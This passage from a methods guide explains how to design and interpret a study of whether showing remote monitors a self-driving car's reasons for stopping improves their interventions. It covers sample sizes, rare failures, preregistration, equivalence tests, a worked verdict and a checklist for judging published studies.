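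Extra versions of the display require more participants. The company might want to add a display with neutral text, such as the street name, to find out whether any line of text would draw attention to the car. According to Brysbaert's simulations, establishing the full pattern with three separate groups takes about 145 people per group when d is 0.4, or 435 in total instead of 200.

### Rare failures

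Only four of the forty scenes per display are silent failures, so the study collects little data on them. Suppose monitors catch 50% of silent failures without reasons and 65% with them. If each participant sees one failure, a study needs about 167 people in each of two groups to detect this difference with 80% power.

More failures per person reduce that number. If each participant sees ten, 17 people per group would be enough if everyone were equally good at catching them. But some people are more alert than others, so ten results from one person are less informative than ten results from ten people. The usual correction is

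Multiplier = 1 + (failures per person − 1) × correlation between one person's results

With a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and each group needs about 32 people.

Staging ten failures takes time, however. At the rate seen in the Coventry study, five cars would make one longer stop every two minutes. If one in ten of those stops were a silent failure, a participant would have to watch for more than three hours to see ten. Fitting all ten into half an hour would lead participants to expect failures and watch more closely than a monitor who sees one a month.

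In the Coventry study, each participant encountered only two stops that needed help but had no amber border, so each person's intervention rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Bogg and Birrell had calculated the sample size for a study of four fleet sizes, and the missing border was an additional test.

### Name one main outcome in advance

The company will also want to measure trust, understanding, workload, response time and more. Every extra test is another chance of a false finding. If the reasons have no effect at all, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of appearing to show one. With eight independent tests, the probability of at least one false finding is

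1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%

In practice the outcomes are correlated, because someone who trusts the display more may also report less workload. The probability is therefore usually below 34%, but still well above 5%.

The simplest protection is to name one primary outcome before the study, here the monitors' score, and base the main conclusion on it. The other measures help explain the result. If the company wants firm conclusions from all eight measures, it can divide the 5% limit by eight and accept only results with p below 0.00625, but it would then need more participants.

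Wang and colleagues tested five outcomes for three effects each. Correcting for these 15 tests means dividing the 5% significance threshold by 15, which gives 0.0033. The interface's effect on overall awareness meets this threshold (p < 0.001). Its effect on understanding does not (p = 0.006), although the paper concludes that interfaces work mainly through understanding. This correction is strict for outcomes that overlap as much as these do, so the effect on understanding may be real, but the result needs repeating. All five outcomes were questionnaire scores. Participants also reported the number, position and order of the hazards after every trial, but the paper's results do not include how accurate these reports were.

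Researchers can also mislead themselves by deciding how to analyse the data after seeing them. They might exclude slow participants, test ten more people, or change a 30-second limit to 20 seconds because that gives a better result. Brysbaert cites Simmons and colleagues, who found that such choices raised the risk of a false finding from 5% to more than 30%.

To preregister a study, researchers publish a dated plan before collecting data. The plan states the primary outcome, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people and the analysis. Researchers may still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which tests they had planned.

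### Show that workload stayed the same

Wang and colleagues conclude that the vest improved awareness "without increasing workload", because workload did not differ significantly between the interfaces (p = 0.46). That p-value means only that differences at least this large would be common if the interfaces had no effect on workload. With only 18 participants, such differences could also be common if the vest added a moderate amount of work. Average workload was slightly higher with the screens and vest together than with the screens alone (4.8 against 4.7 for the car, and 5.8 against 5.4 for the drone).

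The paper reports a power of 0.39 for the workload test, which is low, and even that is probably too high. The same table lists a power of 0.94 for a result with p = 0.072, but power calculated from the observed effect should be only a little above 0.5 when a result narrowly misses significance.

To show that workload stayed about the same, researchers need an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that no test can prove that a difference is exactly zero, but researchers can rule out differences large enough to matter. They set limits, then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies within the limits, they can treat the two displays as equivalent in workload. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

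Suppose the company decides that a change of less than 5 points in the 0–100 NASA-TLX score is unimportant. Its 34 monitors score an average of 2 points higher when shown reasons, and the standard deviation of their individual changes is 12.

- Standard error = 12 ÷ √34 = 2.06
- Ordinary test: t = 2 ÷ 2.06 = 0.97, p = 0.34
- 90% interval = 2 ± 1.69 × 2.06 = −1.5 to 5.5

The increase is not significant in the ordinary test. But the interval extends past 5, so an increase large enough to matter is still possible, and the effect on workload is still unknown. With 80 monitors and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would be −0.2 to 4.2, and the company could conclude that workload had stayed about the same.

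If only an increase would be a problem, the company can test the upper limit alone. This test would not need fewer people here, because data from 34 monitors were not enough to rule out an increase as large as that limit.

Justifying the limit is the hard part. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients with back pain report feeling slightly better once their rating changes by 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale. Workload researchers could similarly ask monitors when a shift starts to feel slightly harder, or find out how many points on the workload scale correspond to an extra missed event. They have to choose the limit before seeing the results, because a wide enough limit makes almost any difference look small.

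Ruling out smaller effects requires more participants. According to Lakens's figures, a study needs about 35 people who each see both displays to rule out effects larger than half a standard deviation. For effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations, Brysbaert gives 215.

### Read the measures together

Only five of the 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues measured awareness, workload and performance together. Relying on a single measure can easily mislead. In the nuclear control room experiment, separate displays made operators worse at detecting faults but did not change their workload or awareness, so the displays would have looked harmless without the performance data.

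| Result with reasons | Probable meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rises, and monitors accept wrong advice more often | The reasons persuade people whether or not they are true | Show the evidence beside the reason, such as an enlarged view of the traffic light, and test again with wrong reasons |
| Understanding improves, but decisions are slower | Monitors use the reasons, but reading them takes time | Check the delay in the most urgent scenes, then shorten the text or show part of it later |
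| Workload falls, and monitors miss more events | They have stopped checking | Do not count the lower workload as a benefit. Stage failures late in a shift and redesign the task so that monitors have to look |
| Trust and self-rated understanding rise, but decisions do not improve | The display is convincing but not useful | Ask questions with right answers to find out what monitors have learned |
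| Trust falls, and monitors catch more failures | Their trust may be better calibrated | Keep the reasons, but check that monitors do not hand over more cars needlessly |

For these monitors, "wrong advice" includes a message implying that a car is fine when it needs help. People who trust automation more may also check it less. In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers with higher trust in the automation paid less attention to monitoring.

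Averages can also suggest a connection that does not exist. Average trust and missed events might both rise because one half of the group trusted more and the other half missed more events. Researchers should check whether the people whose trust rose most also accepted more wrong reasons, though 34 people are too few to measure this well. Detecting a weak correlation of 0.2 takes 194 people, according to Brysbaert.

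### Reach a verdict

Suppose the company's 34 monitors produce these results.

| Cars handed over | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Problem the car reports | 80% | 95% |
| Silent failure | 50% | 40% |
| Wrong reason, help needed | 70% | 40% |
| No help needed | 25% | 10% |
| Score | 45 | 57.5 |

The score rises by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval about 5.5 to 19.5), so the reasons help on the primary outcome. But the gain comes from fewer needless handovers. Across all the scenes that needed help, monitors handed over the car slightly less often with reasons (67.5%) than without them (70%).

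The study also staged a far higher share of failures than a real fleet would have. Suppose that among 10,000 real events, 9,700 need no help, 200 are problems the car reports, 50 are silent failures, and 50 need help but come with a wrong reason. At the rates in the table, showing reasons would cut needless handovers from 2,425 to 970 and missed problems from 80 to 70. Monitors would miss 30 fewer of the problems that cars report, but 20 more of those that cars do not report.

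The reasons therefore increase the total harm from missed problems if missing a problem the car doesn't report is more than one and a half times as bad as missing one it reports. It probably is, because a car that reports a problem has usually stopped and can ask again, while a car that has misread the road may keep driving.

The company should not introduce this version yet. It should keep the reasons for stops, add the evidence behind each one, and repeat the test with more failures. The harm from wrong reasons is clear, with a drop of 30 points, plus or minus about 12. The drop of 10 points for silent failures has a similar margin, so it could be due to chance.

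### Checklist for a published study

- **Comparison:** Did the displays differ only in the feature under test?
- **Failures:** Did the automation sometimes fail while the display showed low risk, and were some explanations wrong?
- **Participants:** Had they done the job, or at least passed a test of their training?
- **Task:** Did they make the decision an operator would make, or only watch and give ratings?
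- **Order:** Did equal numbers of people start with each display, and did the scenes change between displays?
- **Sample size:** Did the researchers calculate it in advance, for the effect they report and not for a different one?
- **Outcomes:** Did they name a primary outcome before collecting data, and do they report everything they measured?
- **Claims of no effect:** Is there an equivalence test or a confidence interval, or only a p-value above 0.05?
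- **Errors:** Are missed problems and needless interventions counted separately?
- **Real conditions:** Would the result hold if failures were as rare as they are in service?
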